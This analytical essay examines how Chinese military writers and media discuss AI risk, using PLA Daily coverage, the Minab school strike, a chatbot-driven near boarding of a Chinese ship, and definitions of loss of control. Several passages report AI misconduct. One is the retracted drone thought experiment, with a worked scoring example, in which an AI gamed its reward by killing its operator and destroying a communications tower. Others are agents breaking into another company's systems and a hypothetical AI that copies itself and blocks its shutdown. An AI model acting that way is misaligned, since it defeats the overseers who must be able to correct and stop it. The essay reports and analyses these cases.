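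None of the articles Lim searched connects false reporting under political pressure with the data that military AI learns from. Lim thinks the connection matters because of Xi's purge of the high command. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone. Officers who have seen their superiors purged may be afraid to report bad news.

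Suppose only 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work, but a nervous officer reports that 90 do. Planning software will schedule an attack that relies on 30 vehicles that can't move. If the brigade also reports a failed exercise as a success, a model trained on that report may recommend the same plan again. The software would make the lie harder to see, because its recommendation would look like neutral calculation.

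Not all military AI depends on such reports. A model that finds submarines learns mostly from sonar recordings, which aren't distorted by anyone's fear for their career. Lim expects the damage to be worst in decision-support systems that use readiness reports, supply data and personnel records. These systems could also appeal most to leaders who distrust their officers.

PLA Daily covers the two parts of the problem, AI data quality and false reporting, separately. About 340 articles over the whole period discuss AI and the quality of its data, and between 50 and 70 a year use terms for false or concealed reporting. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim searched with several sets of terms for articles that joined the two subjects, and found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, tampering by enemies and technical flaws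 in datasets.

Lim offers two explanations. Writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because they would have to say that Xi's purge encourages officers to lie. Or the military may not have recognised the problem. Lim says one can't tell from public sources which is true, and builds the argument only on the first explanation.

Censorship seems the more likely explanation. Writers who know that bad data ruins a model and that units file false reports could easily conclude that those reports could ruin a model. The leadership knows about the false reports, since its new disciplinary rules of late 2025 forbid units from faking their readiness for war or inventing exercise results. The military will also publicly name a company that lies, but blaming a supplier doesn't implicate Xi. In February 2026, a notice on the military's procurement platform banned an IT firm, Shanxi 100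 Trust, for a year over falsified bidding materials, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

Foreign analysts are free to link China's military use of AI with subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had already done so.

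A keyword search could still have missed a cautious version of the argument, such as an officer calling for "realistic" exercise data without mentioning lying. Lim argues that an army can't address a problem that it can't discuss where it "thinks aloud". But while the silence is good evidence of what PLA Daily will print, it is weak evidence that the military can't fix the problem, because the PLA also has classified reports and internal journals, and inspectors could check a brigade's vehicles against its figures without anyone writing about the purge.

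### What military journals add

Technical journals describe the data problem in more detail than the newspaper. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. The PLA researchers complained of having too little real data, especially from air combat and from underwater, where sensors perform poorly. They proposed collecting more data in varied conditions, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that learn from small samples.

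They also worried about the people using the systems. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that because AI can't take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and decide in advance who is accountable. The PLA already uses the term "five incapables" for weaknesses it sees in its officers, including an inability to judge a situation or handle the unexpected. Officers with these weaknesses may also struggle to evaluate an AI system's assessment of a situation.

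Wang and colleagues found little about AI escaping control, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that Chinese military researchers may be uninterested in these risks, underestimate them, discuss them only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian experts.

An earlier study found much more. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Some feared losing control of AI systems or thought officers would trust the systems too much.

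The two studies looked at different kinds of writing, so their findings don't show that the Chinese military stopped worrying after 2022. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles, and some of the others were about strategic stability, ethics or law. The RAND sample relies heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, where an author working on a guidance problem has little reason to discuss how wars start. RAND's researchers also sometimes had to use abstracts because they couldn't get the full text, and abstracts seldom include an author's doubts. PLA Daily published Rong and Hu's article on AGI during the same period, so there was still some discussion of these risks.

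When military researchers do mention escalation, they may present it as something Americans would cause. In one article that Wang and colleagues quote, scholars at the National University of Defense Technology warn that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, but they don't discuss whether such weapons would also make it easier for China to do so.

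Bresnick's articles also help explain what PLA Daily leaves out. Chinese authors wrote openly that their country had not fought a war for more than four decades, that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and that some military data existed only on paper. These admissions are embarrassing, but they are not accusations of lying. An author can apparently write that exercises are too easy to teach AI much about war, but nobody in Lim's corpus writes that AI might learn from exercises with fake results.

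### AI and nuclear command

Chinese civilian and military scholars who write on nuclear weapons discuss escalation at length. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) surveys their work. They fear that AI in nuclear command could make errors nobody can predict or explain, and that leaders with less time to decide could misjudge an attack. They also fear that an enemy could corrupt the data behind a warning or recommendation and set off unintended escalation.

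Their other main fear is AI that works well. China relies on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly with missiles on mobile launchers that are hard to find. If American AI could track those launchers, the United States might be able to destroy many of them, even with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders would then be less confident that they could retaliate and would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Making AI more reliable would not remove this danger and might increase it.

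Yuan finds that these analysts have little trust in AI and want people to remain central to nuclear decisions, but are generally confident that nuclear-armed states can preserve overall stability, partly because they see current uses of AI as limited. Yuan calls Beijing's own position ambivalent. Beijing asks for human control of all "relevant" weapon systems but has declined to join international declarations on military AI. Little public information exists about how far China has put AI into its nuclear forces, so outsiders can't compare these warnings with what China does.

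### Do the warnings slow adoption?

There is more to compare for conventional forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many concerned decision-support systems. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, to recognise targets on land and at sea, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas quickly and expected some to fail.

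The PLA's requests for AI products don't prove that it used them, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the PLA chose suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. However, an award doesn't show that the product worked or that soldiers used it.

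In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI decision-support systems as an alternative to an inexperienced officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily. But that is weak evidence against it, because the newspaper's main readers are serving soldiers, and its editors would have good reason to tell officers that machines can't replace them even if the leadership hoped otherwise.

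PLA Daily publishes both cautious and enthusiastic articles about military AI. Rong and Hu's article appeared in a regular column on intelligentized warfare. Two days later, in the same column, two writers from an air defence brigade described a system that would publish live lists of targets, assign weapons to them and autonomously complete the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues, who quote the article, found one or two PLA Daily articles a month on how AI can strengthen kill chains.

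Wang and colleagues found Chinese media reports of units using AI to manage warehouses, but only concepts, and no public examples of working systems, for making faster battlefield decisions. This difference is the best evidence that caution restrains adoption, as commanders might be holding back because they don't trust the software. But it is at least as likely that battlefield systems are harder to build, or that the military keeps them secret. By January 2026, state television was reporting tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

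The warnings generally seem to accompany the adoption of AI. Chinese military writers rarely tell the PLA to do without a type of AI; they usually ask for better data, better-trained officers and a person in charge. The article on hallucinations was even presented, in its title, as a way to seize "the initiative" in intelligentized warfare. The scholars in Bresnick's study called AI a "double-edged sword" but still favoured developing it, because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning future wars. In April 2026, after the war in Iran, a commentary in the military's mouthpiece called it "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace AI, according to a news summary in Loosley's *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”* (2026).

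The warnings could still affect what the PLA buys. The procurement records end in December 2024, before the articles on AGI, hallucinations and sycophancy appeared, so they can't show whether those articles changed anything. The PLA might later require software that explains its advice or passes tests for sycophancy, which would be real restraint even if the number of purchases kept rising. In the existing records, concern about AI sometimes accompanies more spending on it. For example, one request was for four different models to detect deepfakes, and another was for an "intelligent deepfake system" to make them.

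## How are AI accidents reported when they happen abroad and in China?

PLA Daily's warnings are mostly about what could go wrong with military AI. Chinese readers depend on general news outlets for reports of accidents that have already happened, and the best-known military cases are American. The state broadcaster CCTV and papers such as Global Times and Guancha can report these cases within hours because they relay American journalists' reports. They usually name whoever made a claim, though some of their headlines overstate AI's role, as some American writers do. A civilian accident in China can become national news, as a fatal car crash did in 2025, but the Chinese military decides when anyone may report its accidents.

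The table compares Chinese coverage of four cases.

| | Drone story (2023) | School strike in Iran (2026) | Chinese ship (2026) | Xiaomi car crash (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day after the US denial | Within a day of new findings in September | Within hours of CNN's report | Company's account after three days |
| Main sources | British and American media | American media, foreign scholars | CNN's anonymous sources | Xiaomi, victims' relatives |
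| Cause named | A badly designed score, in a hypothetical case | Old intelligence and reliance on AI | A chatbot's false answer | Disputed |
| Blame | Nobody, after the denial | US Central Command and its software | The US military | Disputed |
| Remedy | Caution with military AI | None, apart from doubts about Japan buying the software | None in Chinese; cooperation with the US in English | More testing, honest advertising |
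| Correction | The denial is the headline | CCTV's later account is fuller but ignores its earlier one | The English version drops a doubtful detail | Xiaomi added answers the same day |

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing at the US Air Force, told a conference in Britain about an AI-controlled drone. He said the AI earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach the drone.

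A badly designed score is enough to make the AI in this story attack its operator, even if it isn't hostile. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that kills the operator first can score 100. Deducting 50 points for the killing makes obeying score higher, but a drone that destroys the tower instead avoids the deduction and can still score 100. AI researchers know of many real cases of software exploiting a score in this way, mostly in games and simulations. These cases probably helped make Hamilton's story believable.

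But nobody had run the test. The Air Force denied the story on the evening of 1 June, the day it reached the international press. The next day the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a note to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports both statements. Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run, but it concluded that the source had withdrawn the claim and no evidence for it remained.

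Huanqiu, the Global Times site, published its report on the morning of 3 June, Beijing time. The headline was accurate: *美军否认进行“AI无人机杀死人类操控员”测试，当事人收回言论* (环球网, 2023), "US military denies 'AI drone kills human operator' test; speaker retracts remarks". Huanqiu quoted the Air Force spokesperson, the Royal Aeronautical Society and Hamilton, who said that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and wouldn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

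Roughly the last third of Huanqiu's article retells the whole story, from the drone's points to its attack on the tower. Most of the retelling is in Hamilton's words, but Huanqiu stated without attribution that the US military had then ordered the AI not to kill its operator, even though the test never took place. It also left out that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Readers needed only two sentences on what Hamilton said to understand what he took back. Anyone who skipped to the retelling would have finished with the drone attacking the tower.

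Up Media (上報), a Taiwanese outlet, covered the story less accurately than Huanqiu, a Party-owned site. It reported that the US military had tested an AI drone and that the drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check claims, judged this "not factual". The volunteers traced the report to the Guardian and then to the Royal Aeronautical Society's page, where they found a correction saying the simulation was a thought experiment, a term they also explained. Taiwan's press is free, so censorship doesn't explain Up Media's mistake. Huanqiu had reason to embarrass the US Air Force, but it put the denial in its headline. The denial was also good for clicks, and Huanqiu opened its report by asking whether the story had just turned upside down. Two articles are too few to compare the two media systems, but they show that a writer can spread a false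 AI story without political instruction.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials at first announced 168 deaths, but a local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 in April.

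President Donald Trump blamed Iran. But The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. By 1 July, according to AP (2026), the administration had still not directly accepted blame or released the investigation's results.

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still listed its building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how the records stayed wrong. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the military's targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on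 manual data entry. Staff later reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three people said senior officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

### What AI had to do with the strike

AI certainly had a large role in the wider campaign. American officers used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude, which summarises documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

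That doesn't show that AI chose the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the US military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed site such as the Minab base would probably have been on a list analysts had built over decades. Officers would have reviewed the site again one or two days before the strike, but if they had only the old information, they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

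In September Bloomberg published findings from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, which gave AI a larger role. CCTV summarised them the next day in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* ("Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to strike on Iranian primary school"; CCTV, 2026). Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

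These accounts are compatible. People let the database go out of date, and others failed to notice because they thought the software was checking it. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described the war as a whole in much the same way. They said the systems had largely done what their makers had programmed them to do, and the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

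Two stronger claims about the school have less support. The first is that Maven itself put the school on a target list because it was working from the old records. This is possible, since Maven does suggest targets, but Albergotti's sources describe how the school could have been listed without Maven adding it. The second is that AI examined the school and misidentified it as a military building. An AI-written summary in OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* blames this kind of "target recognition error", but the summary appears in an entry about a mine-detection contract, and the findings from the Pentagon's investigation point to outdated records instead.

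US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence in response to the mistake in Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares each target with recent maps and photographs could have caught the mistake, as long as staff knew exactly which checks it performed and which they had to do themselves.

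### How Chinese media explained Minab

A CCTV News item of 26 August, republished on China Youth Daily's website, came close to blaming the software alone for the strike on an Iranian primary school. In *美AI系统被指致伊朗小学遭袭 日本仍计划引入引争议* (央视新闻, 2026), CCTV reported that Japan's defence ministry was considering Maven despite accusations that it had caused the strike. CCTV stated as fact that the system had caused heavy civilian casualties in Iran. Further down, it explained that badly outdated American databases had led Maven to keep the school as a target, and it cited analysts who called the strike a double failure, of intelligence and of AI decision-making.

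The experts quoted in the CCTV item were more careful than its opening. An AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that Maven takes over part of people's decisions because it helps choose and rank targets. Craig Jones, a British scholar, held Central Command responsible, saying it had a duty to check that its intelligence was current and had plainly failed to. CCTV used the deaths in Minab mainly to argue against a Japanese purchase of American weapons software. The item is also consistent with the Defence Ministry's complaint in March about armies that give algorithms power over life and death.

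CCTV's report of 20 September was much better. In the headline, CCTV blamed "a series of US errors" and didn't mention AI. The text listed flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI, in that order. It described satellite photographs from 2018 that showed the school's bright walls and football pitch, mentioned the analyst's note from 2019, and included Palantir's reply. CCTV did not tell viewers that this account differed from the one it gave in August. It had less need to, because the August report had at least mentioned the old databases, but viewers who saw only that report would still think that AI had picked the school.

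Guancha covered the same findings that morning in *美军战争初期袭击伊朗女子学校致百余人死亡，被曝当时用了AI技术* (观察者网, 2026). In the headline, Guancha wrote that the US military killed more than 100 people at an Iranian girls' school and "used AI technology at the time". The military did use AI in the campaign, but the headline suggests that AI caused the strike, while the article relays the investigators' conclusion that many small decisions led to it rather than a single disastrous one. The headline also wrongly calls the building a girls' school. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, and according to the Iranian prosecutor, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

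The reported death toll also varied. In August, CCTV reported at least 175 deaths, more than four months after the prosecutor had lowered the official figure to 156. By September, Guancha was using Iran's figure of more than 150. Higher figures had also circulated in the West. Klare's May article, for example, mentioned more than 170.

An American newsletter also exaggerated the role of AI. It covered Bloomberg's findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), but the article also lists old intelligence, staff cuts and a weakened office for protecting civilians. Guancha is loyal to Chinese nationalism and the newsletter to Trump's American opponents, yet both put AI in the headline and the human failures in the text.

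Chinese writers could also resist the temptation. The Fudan University essay on American military AI, for one, declined to blame AI for Minab.

### The Chinese ship

The ship incident is the most important of these cases for relations between China and the United States, although nobody was hurt. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to write the report, which circulated inside the military.

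Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a cargo ship doesn't usually lead to war, but an armed search of a Chinese ship in the middle of a war could have led to shooting between two nuclear powers. An accident like this could become a catastrophe without any AI escaping human control.

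Chinese outlets had the story within hours. Singapore's Straits Times published a summary by the news agency AFP, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), at 4:17 a.m. Beijing time on 19 September. The social media team of Global Times published *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (环球时报, 2026) at 10:52 that morning. By the evening, the Shenzhen outlet Zhi News had published a version crediting Global Times under a more dramatic headline, *AI差点引爆中美冲突？* (直新闻, 2026), "Did AI nearly set off a China-US conflict?" CCTV's website published a few lines on the story with the hashtag "US military nearly fooled by AI", which a Guangzhou newspaper reposted as *最新爆料！美军险因AI军情报告冲上中国船只* (央视网, 2026).

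Global Times followed CNN closely on most points. It kept the anonymous sources, said that the US military had not responded, and passed on CNN's concern that different parts of the government use different AI models with no common safety standard. But it also wrote that, according to the false report, the ship was carrying the parts to Iran. AFP noted that CNN had not specified where the ship was bound, and Guancha's summary of CNN gives no destination. Global Times may have inferred the destination from the war. A shipment to Iran would have given the Americans a much stronger reason to act and made the false accusation against China more serious.

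Global Times ended with social media users' accusation that the US military was blaming AI for its own failings. They pointed out that an analyst had believed the chatbot, and that American intelligence had made terrible mistakes without AI, citing the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have and the bombing of the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. The argument is reasonable, and similar to what Albergotti's sources said about Minab, but it makes the incident a problem for only the Americans to fix, whereas a chatbot failure would be a concern for any army that uses chatbots, including China's.

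The next day, the newspaper drew a different lesson for foreign readers. Its English article, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), left out the complaint about shifting blame and the claim about Iran. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the newspaper that the two countries should cooperate to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could do so without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the established practice of checking intelligence against several sources.

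The Chinese article proposes no such remedy. Both articles describe much the same problem, a chatbot's false answer that nearly led to an armed boarding, but the Chinese one ends by encouraging contempt for American intelligence, while Feng encourages an agreement in the English one. Global Times may have been following up its own story with expert comment, as newspapers often do, rather than planning different messages for two audiences. Either way, people who read only the Chinese article learned that China had nearly been the victim of an American blunder, but not that Chinese experts wanted to work with Washington to prevent another.

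### Civilian accidents, abroad and at home

Chinese journalists relied on foreign reporters' findings for all these military stories. With civilian AI, the first detailed account often comes from the company that made the product. Science and Technology Daily asked in October 2026 whether frequent loss-of-control incidents meant that AI development should slow down, and She Zongming wrote about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems. Both took their examples from the American AI industry, which had begun to publish some of its failures. Companies that publish nothing give Chinese columnists less to write about, so the companies named in such articles aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

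A crash in China in 2025 had a similar source. On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car from one of China's best-known technology companies, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been travelling at 116 kilometres an hour towards a lane closed for roadworks, with Xiaomi's driver assistance switched on. The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over.

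Xiaomi published its account on 1 April, after the crash had become a national story. According to the company's data, the car warned of an obstacle and began to brake, the driver took control about a second later, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, at about 97 kilometres an hour. At 116 kilometres an hour, a car covers 32 metres a second, so the warning came at most about 130 metres before the barrier.

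People can use the same data to blame either the driver or the software. The driver was in control when the car crashed, as the rules for driver assistance require. But the software had handed over control when it met a problem it couldn't solve, leaving the driver only a few seconds to respond. Similarly, Central Command staff were formally responsible for checking their targets, and Palantir said that finding flaws in the data wasn't its job. PLA Daily's advice to leave the final decision to a person has the same weakness if that person has no time or reason to question the machine.

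Chinese coverage of the crash went beyond the company's version. Relatives asked publicly whether the doors had locked and why the car had burned. Xiaomi published further answers the same day, and its founder, Lei Jun, promised not to evade the questions. Unlike in the official routine for disasters such as the capsized boats in Guizhou, a private company rather than Xinhua gave the most detailed account, and the public could dispute it.

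The authorities then treated the Anhui crash as a problem of product safety and advertising. On 16 April the industry ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating what it could do. In September it published a draft compulsory safety standard for such systems. Better information is a sensible remedy, because buyers who thought they had a self-driving car misunderstood what the software could do, like the officers who expected Maven to check its own data. But the authorities' response was limited to driver assistance, whereas Science and Technology Daily responded to incidents involving AI agents at American laboratories by asking whether the whole technology was moving too fast.

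The difference is partly justified. A car with driver assistance can kill the people in and around it, while an agent that breaks into other companies' computers without permission may be an early sign of something much harder to stop. But Chinese officials can also do more about a Chinese car than about an American model, and a narrow remedy suits an industry they want to grow.

### Accidents in the two militaries

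The US government has disclosed little about military AI accidents. According to Guancha, it finished most of its investigation of Minab months before Bloomberg's article, but has not published it. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, CCTV reported, but by September the government had still not publicly admitted it. The military may also lack the records needed for full disclosure. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes.

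The public knows about these cases mostly because people can investigate them and publish what they find. Officials spoke anonymously to CNN and Bloomberg. Airwars collected names from Iranian families and news reports. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the military had used AI in Iran. Some early reports were wrong, including much of the initial blame on AI, but later reporting could correct them.

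Chinese journalists don't have this freedom when they cover the PLA, because of the March 2025 rules on military information. An anonymous Chinese officer who told a reporter about a chatbot's mistake would probably be committing a crime, and the reporter would have nowhere to publish the story. Chinese outlets can therefore cover a near miss with an American chatbot within hours but might never hear about a similar mistake in a Chinese headquarters.

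A lack of reported PLA accidents would reveal little about whether any had happened. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the PLA had a fatal accident with an AI system last year, and that censorship would keep 95% of such accidents out of the news. If no report appears, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 49%. If journalists were free enough to uncover and report half of such accidents, the lack of a report would lower it to 33%. These numbers are invented, but in general, a lack of reports is weaker evidence when censorship is more effective.

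Silence would not be evidence of a cover-up either, because there may have been nothing to report. The PLA has had fewer opportunities for the worst kind of accident because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. O'Connor gives a figure of 13,000 targets for the first month of the Iran war alone. An army that fires thousands of missiles with the help of new software will probably kill more people by mistake than one that uses similar software in exercises, even if the army at war has better software and more careful officers.

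A fair comparison would therefore need a rate, such as the number of serious errors per thousand uses of a system. The PLA doesn't publish the number of errors or the number of uses. The Pentagon couldn't provide the number of uses either, if its spokesperson was right that it can't tell which of its strikes used AI.

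## Do Chinese and American audiences understand the same risks?

Chinese and American readers often learn about AI risk from the same reports, such as CNN's account of the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. They could still understand the danger differently by giving the same words different meanings, disagreeing about how likely the harm is, or blaming different people for it. For example, a Chinese and an American officer could define loss of control the same way and both think it likely, while each expects the other's army to cause it.

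The evidence suggests that Chinese and American specialists define the risks in overlapping but different ways. The two publics differ widely in their general attitude to AI but less in their specific fears. They seem furthest apart on whom to blame, though pollsters have hardly asked about that.

### What counts as loss of control

*Shikong* appears in Xi's speeches and in TC260's framework, but Chinese writers still had no established definition of it for AI in late 2025, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry.

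Li Qiang treats loss of control as the absence of control, which occurs when a system stops following rules or human intentions, or when people can no longer manage it.

This makes "loss of control" a very broad term. The chatbot that reported nuclear parts in a ship's cargo didn't do what its user intended, so it would arguably count, even though officials called off the operation in time. Many American engineers would call that an error and reserve "loss of control" for a system that people can't stop. Li Qiang also includes cases where terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In those cases the AI does what its user wants, but dangerous knowledge has escaped control. American researchers usually call this misuse. Two experts could therefore agree that loss of control is a grave threat while one is thinking of terrorists using AI and the other of an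 AI that people can't stop.

To define "control" more precisely, Li Qiang borrows two tests from international law, which courts use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if there is proof that it directly ordered that act. Li Qiang suggests replacing the armed group with an AI system. The table applies both tests, and both halves of the definition, to three invented incidents.

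| Incident | Does it do what people intended? | Can people supervise and stop it? | Overall control? | Effective control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army's drone attacks a truck nobody told it to attack, then obeys an order to return | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drone loses its radio link, then destroys the target its operator had ordered it to destroy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A military AI copies itself to outside computers and blocks attempts to shut it down | No | No | No | No |

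All three incidents are losses of control under Li Qiang's definition, but only the AI that copies itself fails the legal test of overall control. In the attack on the truck, the army had overall control because it planned and equipped the drone's mission, but it lacked effective control because nobody ordered that attack.

The legal tests fit machines imperfectly. The drone without a radio link passes both tests because a person ordered the attack, yet nobody could call it back if children walked up to the target. Courts also designed the tests to assign responsibility, not to measure safety. A state that lacked effective control over a militia can use that fact in its defence. An army could argue that a strike nobody ordered was not its own act, which would reward it for supervising its weapons badly. Li Qiang offers the tests only as an analogy and doesn't choose between them.

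### What translators lose with *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose one or use both. Matt Sheehan faces this choice repeatedly in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper. He translates Xi's 2018 demand as AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". He also describes an "algorithm security self-assessment report" that Chinese rules require from some companies, and notes that "safety" would be an equally good translation there.

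The reporting requirement covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a political concern that neither English translation of *anquan*, "safety" or "security", fully conveys to an American reader. The related phrase "content *anquan*" largely refers to finding illegal material online.

A translator who always writes "safety" will make Chinese officials sound more like American AI safety researchers than they are, while one who always writes "security" will hide the officials' interest in accidents, including the risk that AI might escape human control. Using both words keeps both meanings but may attribute two ideas to a Chinese writer who had only one. Sheehan decides case by case. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he calls an industry body founded in September 2023 the "Safety and Security Governance Committee" because its work seems to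 cover both.

Chinese readers can also miss the distinction between "safety" and "security", because *anquan* can mean either. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a change of priorities. A translator who uses *anquan* for both words would give the institute the same name before and after.

### Polls of the two publics

Chinese survey respondents are far more positive about AI than American ones. Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the results. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of the Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services" using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, so they were probably thinking of maps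 and chatbots rather than superintelligence.

A KPMG survey of 47 countries found a similar gap, but both figures were lower. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. Asking about risks instead of drawbacks may have made people more cautious, though the samples also differed. Stanford HAI warns that the KPMG survey was online and that such surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

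Few pollsters have asked Chinese people about extinction. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They took many of their questions from American polls, mostly from 2023, which allows a rough comparison.

| Question | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% yes | 51% to 61% yes |
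| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes | 67% at least moderately likely |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes | 55% to 82% yes, depending on the wording |
| Where does AI rank among possible causes of human extinction? | Last | Last |

The students were less willing than American adults to pause AI, but they worried about it more in daily life. Both groups ranked AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction. When asked directly whether AI could threaten the human race, 17% of the students were worried and 64% were not. In an American poll by YouGov, 44% called AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely. The two questions measure different things, since a person can think extinction is fairly likely in the distant future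 without worrying about it.

The survey also asked students about the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". 60.7% disagreed, 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li interpret the result as support for cooperation. That is the most natural reading, but a student who thought AI could never be safe, even with cooperation, would also have disagreed. Some students may have chosen the answer that seemed politically safe, because cooperation is official Chinese policy and they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Students at China's two most selective universities also don't represent the country.

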